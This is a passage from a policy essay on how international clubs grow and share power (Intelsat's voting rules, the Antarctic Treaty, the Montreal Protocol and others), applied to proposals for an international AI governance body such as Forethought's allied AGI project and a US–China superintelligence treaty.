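Six cases cannot show how often enlargement succeeds, and well-known clubs are more likely than others to have survived. Small informal clubs that failed early may have left hardly any records.

One failure is especially relevant to AI chips. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom, which had 17 members by the end. Any member could veto another's sale. They dissolved CoCom in 1994, when the Cold War had ended and its purpose was no longer clear. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 countries, including Russia, but let each government decide on its own exports. Anyone who looked only at Wassenaar would see successful growth and miss the loss of the veto.

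The comparison also leaves out clubs that never wanted to grow. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has had the same five members since 1956. They share some of their most sensitive secrets, and a larger group would probably share less. The Five Eyes may be a better precedent than the WTO for a joint AI project that holds dangerous models.

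It is also unclear whether enlargement caused the changes in depth. FATF and the NSG both gained members and tightened their rules when governments were newly alarmed about terrorism or nuclear proliferation, and that alarm could explain both changes. The cases show that a club can grow and deepen at the same time, but they are weak evidence that growth helps it deepen.

### How long did it take?

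Most of these clubs had decades to develop:

| Change | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| From GATT to the WTO | 1948–1995 | 47 |
| From China's application to its entry | 1986–2001 | 15 |
| From the NSG's first guidelines to its rule on inspecting all of a buyer's sites | 1978–1992 | 14 |
| From FATF's founding to its first list | 1989–2000 | 11 |
| From 8 to 77 signatories of the Artemis Accords | 2020–2026 | 6 |
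| From Russia's place on FATF's list to its membership | 2000–2003 | 3 |

An entry negotiation as long as China's, begun at the first summit on frontier AI in November 2023, would end in late 2038. DeepSeek, by contrast, was less than two years old when it released its January 2025 model. A country's laboratories could go from unimportant to dangerous during the fifteen years a club took to admit it.

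The two quickest changes in the table involved either light duties or strong pressure. An AI body with demanding rules would therefore need either a way to exert pressure early on or the most important states among its founders. Leaving China out and expecting it to converge would mean betting that there is as much time as the trade negotiators had.

Clubs have sometimes moved much faster after a shock. The nuclear suppliers began meeting within a year of India's test, and FATF took seven weeks to agree on its rules against terrorist financing. FATF could do this because it already had a secretariat and a set of standards, and its members were used to reviewing one another. The IAEA's existing guidelines had similarly helped negotiators after Chernobyl. A small AI club could prepare by drafting stricter rules and testing its inspection methods in advance, but it would still depend on the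 first serious accident being alarming enough to change governments' minds yet limited enough to leave them time to act.

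## Which founding terms make enlargement easier?

A small club that hopes to grow can also set out in its founding agreement how new members will join and how much influence they will have. For example, Intelsat, the satellite communications venture of 1964, started with rules that heavily favoured the United States and a promise from its founders to replace them later.

### Intelsat's quick start

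In August 1962 the US Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that would build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which draws lessons for a joint AI project, reports that within a month the US government decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and expected developing countries to insist on one vote each. Western European governments bargained as a bloc, so the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

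The negotiators finished in two years. The treaty listed 19 prospective members and took effect for 11 of them on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

This speed let the United States shape the technology. The telephone company AT&T was planning medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have connected rich countries. The US government preferred satellites in a much higher orbit, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler stations. With Comsat as manager, Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969.

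In return, the United States agreed to renegotiate. The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference. The new arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and give all parties a chance to influence policy. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again later and the Americans tried to prolong the interim period.

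### Who could outvote whom?

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. When new members joined, everyone's share shrank in proportion, but newcomers' original shares could not total more than 17%. The founders would therefore keep at least 83% of what they started with.

The treaty's annex gives the first US share as 61.0%. The guaranteed minimum was 83% of that, or 50.6%. Forethought gives the two figures as 60.1% and 50.5%, but 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%, which would have left the United States without a majority.

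| | Votes with all 19 listed members | Votes if newcomers filled their 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after sixty days, on some matters | 69.5 | 59.1 |

The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the financial terms for new members, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. No group could reach that total without the United States, so it had a veto, but it also needed partners with at least 12.5 votes between them. Britain and France together had 14.5, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. A united Europe could therefore block a major decision.

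It could not always do so for long. If the committee had not decided within sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 for certain choices about the first satellites, such as their type, budget and launch. Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply exactly that margin.

Enlargement would have weakened Europe further. If newcomers had held 17 votes, the United States could have got the extra 12.5 it needed from them, without any other founder's support. The cap on newcomers' votes protected the American majority but not the Europeans' ability to block decisions. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, though members bargain differently when they know who would win a vote.

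The ceiling limited newcomers' votes much more than their number. Doyle and Miller (1968) report in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal US State Department papers, that since 1966 the committee had admitted small countries with a share of 0.05% each. At that rate, 340 countries could have joined before reaching the ceiling. But a seat on the committee required 1.5%, so thirty such countries would have had to combine their shares to get one. Thirteen Arab countries did form a joint group.

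Any ITU member could join Intelsat, but the committee set the price of entry. Setting the price was a major decision, so the United States could veto the terms, and with some allied votes it could have made entry too expensive for an unwelcome applicant. Intelsat nevertheless grew to about 69 members by early 1969. The founders had little reason to keep newcomers out, because they brought more traffic without threatening anyone's control.

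### What the United States gave up

Before the conference, the United States proposed limiting any member to half the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. This would have preserved its veto, since it expected to hold more than a third of the votes for several years. Doyle and Miller judged that a permanent veto was "not obtainable" because European opposition would be too strong. They suggested that the United States trade it for a concession, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years.

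The treaty required a new agreement but did not specify how members would adopt one, so any government that disliked the result could argue that it was still entitled to the old terms. The proposed remedy was approval by two thirds of members and fair compensation for those who left.

The talks took 27 months, and membership rose to 79 during that time, according to Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Washburn, who led the US delegation for the later part of the talks, recalled that a major breakthrough came in May 1970 from a compromise by Japan and Australia, two of the countries the United States had originally brought in as a counterweight.

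The new agreement, reprinted by DIPublico as *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), capped each governor's share of the votes at 40% and divided any excess equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States was entitled to 50% and there were 20 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point.

The board could then decide an important question with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held. The United States could still block the first route alone with its 40% of the votes, but it needed three other governors to block the second. These rules met European governments' demand that no two or three leading members be able to impose or prevent a decision.

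The United States also gave up its insistence on a single worldwide system. Members could set up regional satellites after consulting the organisation, whose findings were only recommendations. Comsat kept most of its management role for another six years under contract, and the headquarters stayed in Washington. By the time the agreement took effect in February 1973, the United States had made the early choices it cared about most, so it gave up less than the change in votes suggests.

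### Why did Intersputnik stay small?

The Soviet Union and eight allies signed an agreement in November 1971 to create Intersputnik, a rival system to Intelsat. The agreement describes Intersputnik as "an open international organization", and it offered more equal terms than Intelsat, with one vote for each member. Yet few countries outside the Soviet bloc joined.

Forethought points out that Soviet satellite technology was behind and that most of the country's long-distance traffic was domestic, which gave Moscow little reason to build a large international network. Intersputnik also arrived late, and a telephone network is more useful when it reaches more people. Intelsat had more than 80 member countries by 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. COMSAT (1970) reported that even Yugoslavia, a communist country outside the Soviet bloc, had joined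 by early 1970. Washburn noted that by 1985 the Soviet Union itself was using Intelsat without being a member.

So an equal vote was not enough to attract countries to a body that had less to offer them. Open membership may not be enough for WAICO either if China does not supply the access to AI it has promised. But AI models are easier to replace than a telephone network, since a country can use a rival's model without losing contact with anyone. An early lead in members would therefore protect an AI body less than it protected Intelsat.

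### Entry criteria and the vote on admission

Intelsat's list of eligible states was unusually clear. Founders who want more control can invite countries case by case, as the G7 does. This protects members' privacy and their freedom to choose compatible partners, but an excluded country may never learn why.

Published criteria give applicants a known standard to work towards and grounds to complain if members ignore it, but they protect applicants poorly when the members also judge who has met them. The UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that can and will carry out its obligations. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members may not add other conditions, such as requiring the admission of another state at the same time. The Cold War rivals still kept blocking each other's candidates until December 1955, when the UN admitted 16 countries in a single bargain.

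The European Union has had published membership criteria since 1993, but any member can still block an applicant. Greece held up North Macedonia for years over the country's name. After North Macedonia changed its name in 2019, first France and then Bulgaria delayed entry talks, which opened in July 2022.

A consensus rule like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's also becomes harder to satisfy as a body grows. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to an applicant, independently of the others. An applicant would have a 54% chance of getting into a body of 12 but a 29% chance of getting into a body of 24. If three objections were needed to block an applicant, the chances would be 98% and 88%. Real objections are not independent, since allies often object together, but the example shows how each enlargement can make the next one less likely.

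Majority voting prevents a single hostile member from blocking an applicant, but the losing side may include a member the body needs. In October 2011 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law then required the United States, which supplied about 22% of the agency's budget, to stop paying. If an AI body admitted a rival of the United States or China over that country's objections, it might gain one country with an AI laboratory but lose another.

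A body could combine the two approaches by letting inspectors judge whether an applicant meets the technical criteria, then admitting any that does unless at least three members object. This resembles Intelsat's rule that all but three governors can make a decision. To keep the United States and China involved, founders might give each of them a separate veto over states with frontier laboratories and apply the general rule to all other applicants. That would protect the two leading states but disadvantage their most likely competitors.

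### Full and partial membership

Founders can also separate joining from voting. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 began with 12 countries and is open to every UN member, but a newcomer gets a vote only after showing its interest in Antarctica through "substantial scientific research activity". Of the nearly 60 members, 29 now have votes and are called consultative parties.

Requiring countries that later joined the Antarctic Treaty to do research in Antarctica before they could vote protected those already active there from being outvoted by countries with nothing at stake. It also allowed the rules to become stricter as membership grew. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining, and the ban took effect in 1998. But the research was expensive, and Poland, which joined in 1961, did not get a vote until 1977. In the 1980s Malaysia led complaints at the UN that an exclusive club controlled Antarctica.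 The existing voting members also decide by consensus whether a country has done enough research, and in recent years they have failed to agree on applications by Canada and Belarus.

An AI body could similarly give votes to states that provide inspectors or open their data centres to inspection. It should not require voting members to have a frontier laboratory, because countries might then build one to gain a vote. Critics have raised a milder version of this concern about Antarctica, where some countries may have built research stations partly for political status.

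The International Energy Agency shows the risk of fixing eligibility too narrowly. Sixteen oil-importing countries founded it in 1974 to share supplies in an emergency, and its treaty allows only OECD members to join. Members with net oil imports must also hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of those imports. The OECD rule guarantees that members have broadly similar economies, and it excludes non-OECD countries without anyone having to vote against them.

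Energy demand later moved to countries outside the OECD. China became an "association country" in 2015, which lets it take part in some of the agency's work without a vote or a duty to hold emergency stocks. India requested full membership in 2023, but members could not admit it unless India joined the OECD or they changed the treaty. An AI organisation that relied on OECD membership would face the same problem with both countries from the beginning.

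Partial membership is most useful when newcomers accept real duties before they gain full rights. But founders can leave a newcomer in the lower tier indefinitely, so a fair agreement would set a date for reviewing the newcomer's status and require founders to give reasons for refusing full membership.

### Changing form after the founding

A framework convention also separates joining from accepting demanding rules. This kind of treaty sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. A country can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined this model for AI. For example, many states might agree on incident reporting in a convention, while those with frontier laboratories accept inspections in a protocol.

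The ozone agreements are the most encouraging precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few specific duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. It restricted trade in them with non-members and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries with the cost. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

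The protocol also made it easier to tighten existing limits. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of them can vote to speed up the reduction of a listed chemical, provided they include most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change then binds all members without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, and each country can choose whether to ratify it. An AI protocol could use the quicker procedure to lower a computing threshold.

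A framework convention lets reluctant states join without accepting the strictest duties, and lets keen states move ahead. But it can also delay the keen states. Parties to the 1992 climate convention never agreed on a general voting rule, so they normally adopt new agreements by consensus, and a few reluctant members can hold up the rest. Founders of an AI convention could avoid this by allowing any sufficiently large group of members to open a protocol. They could also use a protocol to exclude others, by reserving its technology for the first countries to sign or giving those countries a veto over later applicants.

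Informal bodies can also change their form. The G7 created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The forum soon added a few other financial centres and had 12 member countries and territories by 2009. During the global financial crisis, it invited the remaining G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission to join. G20 leaders then relaunched it in April 2009 as the Financial Stability Board, with a stronger mandate.

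Members of the Financial Stability Board agreed to apply international financial standards and undergo peer reviews, so their commitments grew as the membership did. In January 2013 the Board became an association under Swiss law, which gave it legal personality without a treaty, but its charter still created no legal duties for its members. Vabulas and Snidal's figures suggest that informal bodies fairly often become more formal in this way, though they usually stop well short of a treaty.

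The Board's terms protected its larger members, which have up to three seats each in its main meeting. Smaller members have one or two, although the Board decides by consensus. Other countries cannot join simply by meeting a standard. About 70 take part through regional groups that give advice but do not make the Board's decisions. An AI club could grow the same way without waiting for ratification, but it would still have no right to enter a laboratory.

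### Do founders keep a promise to share power?

Founders often ask latecomers to accept unequal terms now in exchange for a better deal later. Intelsat is a more reassuring example than other cases. Its founders kept that promise, although the new agreement took effect three years after the original target date.

The UN Charter required members to consider holding a review conference if none had taken place within ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but it still has not. All five permanent members of the Security Council, which have the most power to lose, would have to ratify any amendment.

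The International Monetary Fund eventually kept a later promise to give emerging economies more votes. In December 2010 its members agreed to shift more than 6% of its voting shares to these economies and aimed to finish by October 2012. The United States had enough votes to block the change, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015. During the delay, China began setting up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

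These cases suggest that Intelsat's founders kept their word because its largest member expected its own share of the traffic to fall, needed other countries to build ground stations, and faced governments that wanted their own regional systems. The permanent members of the Security Council have never faced comparable pressure to give up their vetoes. The cases are too few to show how often founders keep their word.

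An expiry date can create some of that pressure, because the powerful members lose the agreement if they refuse to renegotiate it. Intelsat's interim treaty had no expiry date and remained in force until members replaced it, so the United States could have kept its advantage longer by stalling. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, partly in return for promises on disarmament and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Neither aim has been achieved, and countries without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

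Expiry dates are risky for agreements that impose limits. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension. If an AI treaty expired, laboratories could legally exceed its limits while governments argued about new ones. Founders could instead keep the safety limits in force and put an expiry date only on their own extra votes. They would then have to persuade the other members to renew those votes, and could not threaten to let the limits lapse.

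A promise about votes would be harder to rely on in a joint project to develop AI than it was in Intelsat. In 1964 the United States expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead in AI to grow. A fixed timetable for reducing the leader's votes would be more dependable than a duty to negotiate, but it would help only if the other members could enforce their decisions. Intelsat could not work without its ground stations, which the members owned. If one country held the only copies of a jointly built model on its own servers, it could keep using the model even after losing a vote. Other members would need some physical control, such as a share of the computing power or part of the security keys, before they paid for the project.

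## What do proposals for an AI body recommend?

Most published plans for an AI body follow one of five designs. They differ on founding members and legal form largely because they give the body different tasks.

| Design | Legal form | Founders | Route to growth | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied project | Treaty, with interim terms | United States and eight allies | Sale of shares, and benefits for outsiders that cooperate | Washington would rather share control of AI than build it alone |
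| US–China core | Treaty | United States and China | Benefits for joining, then sanctions for refusing | Both governments come to fear superintelligence more than each other |
| Conditional safety treaty | Treaty | Any group that includes the United States and China | Shared benefits and access to trade | Government testers can recognise a dangerous model, and governments will act on the result |
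| Middle-power coalition | Informal at first | Britain and similar countries | More middle powers, then a bargain with the superpowers | Members have something Washington needs and will stick together |
| Overlapping bodies | Mostly informal | Different for each body | Each body grows separately | Loose promises lead to firmer ones |

### Nine allies building AI together

The most detailed plan for a joint project, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), borrows heavily from Intelsat. It describes an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

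Forethought proposes that the founders be the Five Eyes countries, which already share secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. It leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would need the proposed organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their total roughly measures the size of a training run.

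Members would hold shares in the project, and states would vote in proportion to their shares:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

The United States could win ordinary votes on its own. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so if they all agreed, they could override every later member, even on amending the treaty.

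The sale of the remaining shares would also affect the balance among the founders, because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If only shares already held by states count, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%) before the first sale, enough to reach two thirds without any partner. The same would happen if companies later bought the whole 23%. The smaller founders would then depend on the rule that six founders must agree, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves that rule out. They would have good reason to insist on that rule and to prefer governments to companies as buyers.

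Forethought's proposal also aims to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the data centres would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. This would give the smaller founders some of the physical control that Intelsat's members had through their ground stations. But a founder might use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

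The United States would gain funding, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips by agreeing to this proposal. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and at that price the eight partners would contribute $150 billion. If the United States refused, its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very believable, since the United States would give up so little by agreeing.

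The growth of Pax Silica weakens this argument. At least five of the eight proposed partners have joined, so the United States already gets some cooperation on supply chains without giving other countries a vote on its AI. Forethought thinks American leaders would accept much larger sacrifices if they believed that AI might soon improve explosively, but that they probably won't believe this.

China is probably the greater difficulty. A project designed to get decisively ahead gives China a reason to race or to steal the models, and Forethought concedes that a UN-led project would be more likely to include it. The proposal would reward outside countries that stop training frontier models. These countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10%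 shareholding. Half of that 10% would be split equally among them and half by population. If every country outside the founding nine qualified, India would receive about 1% of the project and Tuvalu about 0.03%.

Those terms are generous to a country without a frontier laboratory, but China would have to stop its frontier training before it received anything. It could gain more influence only by buying shares, and those shares could never block a decision that all the founders agreed on. Enlargement could therefore fail as soon as a country with a lot to give up applies.

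Another weakness is the timing of the permanent agreement, which members would have to settle within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to settle it much earlier. It argues that countries can agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it, but that a country that already has superintelligence no longer has an incentive to share. A review before AGI would give later members a better chance of improving their terms.

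### The United States and China first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to prevent what Forethought's project would build. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's members would need approval, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

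The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵, so the ceiling would have to fall 81-fold to keep capabilities where they were. The limit of 16 chips would also have to fall below one chip within three years, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. They consider that unacceptable, so they would rather prohibit the narrow field of research that produces these savings.

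Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would at first control the governing council alone, but other countries would have to join fairly soon. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

To persuade other states to join, the two founders would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a stronger measure. Only parties to the agreement could own or operate the chips that might lead to superintelligence, so membership would be valuable to almost any country with plans for AI, even if it cared little about the danger.

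However, the founders cannot deny chips to outsiders without the help of the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Those countries could demand seats on the council in return, and the draft allows for adding states with this kind of leverage. But Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the rules can adapt quickly. Enlargement could fail if the Netherlands or Japan asks for a vote, because the founders would have to choose between losing a supplier and making their rules harder to update.

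Scher and colleagues accept that neither government wanted such an agreement in mid-2025, but they believe that leaders who understood the risk would change their minds, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. They also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. American steps towards an incident hotline with China fit the beginning of that plan, but they are weak evidence that restrictions would follow, because a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any AI capability.

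Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments will not trust each other, so their proposal relies on inspections, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, likewise called in September 2026 for a pact that does not depend on trust. Verification can remove the need to trust a rival about what it is doing now, but it is less useful for judging whether the rival will still want the agreement in five years.

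*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a different bargain, which would let development continue. The United States and China could promise in advance that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper argues that each country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

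Such a deal becomes harder as one side pulls ahead, because the range of terms both sides would accept narrows. Suppose that a country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so that each extra bit matters less than the last. A country with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 0.8 and would accept any guaranteed share above 64%. Its rival values the race at 0.2 and would accept anything above 4%. Both would accept a deal giving the leader between 64% and 96%, a range of 32 percentage points. The range would be 50 points with even chances, but only 9.5 if the leader had a 95% chance.

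The arithmetic holds only if the winner keeps its promise, which is the hardest part. A country with superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to a treaty. The promise would be more believable if the rival could verify, before the race ended, that the leading models would act on it, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

### A pause only after a failed audit

A government that doubts advanced AI is dangerous has little reason to accept a ban, but it might accept a rule that applies only if testers find a problem. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review earlier plans in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and propose a treaty with such a rule. Developers of any model above a computing threshold would have to let government AI safety institutes examine it during training. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the developer's home state would have to ensure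 that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. This is probably sensible, because the proposals they reviewed would start regulating at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Institutes could also revise the threshold without a new treaty. The draft makes no exception for an international laboratory, whereas some earlier plans allow only a joint laboratory to train the largest models.

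The plan depends on tests that can detect danger, and these are still unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

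Scholefield and colleagues respond by adding other evidence. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security, risk management and attitude to safety, and institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below an agreed level. This improves the plan, but governments would still have to decide whether developers must prove safety or institutes must prove danger. If the tests were inconclusive, development would stop under the first rule and continue under the second. The draft's wording is closer to the first, since institutes should be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable. A government that expected its companies to pass easily might hesitate once it saw how often the results were unclear.

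Another difficulty is that each country would largely judge its own companies. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so members would have to accept one another's results. Scholefield and colleagues insist that the treaty include the United States and China. When they wrote, China had no official safety institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

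The existing network of institutes is a natural starting point for this treaty, but its enlargement could first fail over adding China. Members would have to decide which Chinese body to recognise, and then rely on its judgement of Chinese models without seeing all the evidence. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Inspections would help, but they would bring back the arguments over staff, secrecy and access that a network of national institutes had avoided.

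They consider shared benefits and trade to be the most promising incentives for attracting other members. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This supports linking an AI treaty to market access, but it doesn't show that a trade penalty would make a safety treaty as effective as a trade treaty.

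### A coalition of middle powers

Countries without leading laboratories could also organise before the superpowers agree. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) notes that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and urges Britain to help. In December Chatham House put more emphasis on winning American and Chinese support.

The two recommendations are compatible if the coalition is meant to prepare a common position for talks with the United States and China, but they conflict if its members expect to limit the most capable models by themselves. A coalition without either country could still buy computing power jointly or compare test results.

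Opinions differ on how much bargaining power middle powers have. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the United States needs them to beat China. It recommends that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. They would need an alternative in case the United States cut them off, and the essay argues that siding with China is the only one that makes sense.

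That threat would be hard to believe from countries that depend on American military protection. Carrying it out could also leave them worse off than losing access to the best models. Forethought lists less drastic options, including banning their citizens from working on American AI projects and building a joint competitor patterned on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. These threats are more believable, but a competitor would take years to build.

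The coalition's members are trying to strengthen their positions individually. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the British government's Sovereign AI unit invests in young companies much as a venture capital firm would. Vietnam aims to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Such investments might eventually give a coalition more to bargain with. They also give its members different interests, since a country that assembles chips for American companies will not want to threaten those companies' supply.

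Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* questions whether middle powers will stick together, concluding that they still side with the United States by default when they have not built a framework of their own. Japan and South Korea, for example, joined Pax Silica despite growing doubts about whether they could trust the United States. The European Union joined later, in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it, and Brookings sees this as a sign of how divided Europe is.

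Supporters of a coalition can accept this evidence and reply that it shows why one is needed. They may be right, but the evidence also suggests how their plan could fail. Adding more middle powers should be easy while membership requires little of them. Difficulty would begin when the coalition asked its members to refuse something, such as an American offer of chips in exchange for dropping a testing rule. Washington could make the offer to one country at a time, and each that accepted would weaken the others' position.

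The next danger would come when the coalition invited the United States to join. If members had already agreed on mandatory testing, the United States could ask for an exemption as a condition of joining, and they might accept because their rules would have little effect without it. Forethought recommends forming a coalition of democracies before talks with the United States because they would have more bargaining power together. The coalition would be in a stronger position still if its members agreed in advance which rules they would not give up.

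### Many bodies instead of one

In the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 proposal, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick recommend a "regime complex", a loose set of institutions with different members and tasks, because they think no single body could do everything. They expect rivalry between the great powers, their different approaches to regulation and slow ratification to prevent a comprehensive treaty. Early progress would come from non-binding agreements and shared norms, which might later lead to binding agreements.

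Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend strengthening existing institutions and improving coordination between them. They consider these institutions a promising foundation, but weak, and name competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities as obstacles to deeper cooperation.

As predicted, states have since built several bodies (WAICO, Pax Silica and the UN's panel and dialogue), and some have joined more than one. There is much less evidence that informal promises are becoming binding. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, even the informal bodies that became more formal usually just added a secretariat.

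Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the companies that supply AI, and that new mechanisms could be hollow. The second danger seems more serious for advanced AI, because companies can often adapt a product to two sets of standards, at some cost, but bodies that only discuss dangerous models don't protect people from them.

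Defenders of overlapping bodies reply that the realistic alternative is no agreement at all. Klein and Patrick, like Roberts and colleagues, point to climate change, where treaties, scientific panels, small groups of states and private coalitions deal with different parts of the problem. The example supports their claim that such a system can survive and grow. It is weaker evidence that the system gets results, since world emissions were still rising decades after governments signed the first climate treaty.

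This design makes it easy to add members, because each body can set whatever terms attract them. But when some members want to turn a shared principle into a duty, nobody has the authority to stop a reluctant government from saying that another body is already dealing with the matter, or from turning to one that requires less.

A framework convention could reduce this problem by bringing several agreements under one treaty. Villalobos and Maas, in work that Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, because a convention on AI might otherwise be too broad to produce any. They also recommend creating an institution at the start to oversee verification. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine possible protocols, covering global benefits and legitimate decision-making as well as risks. With so many subjects, negotiators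 could make progress on the easy ones for years and still call the convention a success, so the timetable should schedule at least one difficult protocol early.

### Is there enough political support?

Under all the treaty proposals, governments would have to give something up before a disaster has happened. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that preventive agreements of this kind lack political support. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) describes coordination as close to impossible under current political and economic conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first while middle powers struggle with a widening gap in AI capacity. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to use the aftermath to advance cooperation.

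Treaty drafters partly agree. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. Scher and colleagues do not want to wait, because once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. More chips will also have spread by then, and some may be in secret facilities.

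The September call for control of frontier models and the Paris Call, both later in 2026, count somewhat against the pessimists because neither required a catastrophe. But the participating governments gave up almost nothing, and the US government was still resisting new institutions, so Leicht's argument remains strong when applied to a ban or a binding ceiling. It is weaker when applied to incident reporting and common tests, which many governments and companies already say they want.

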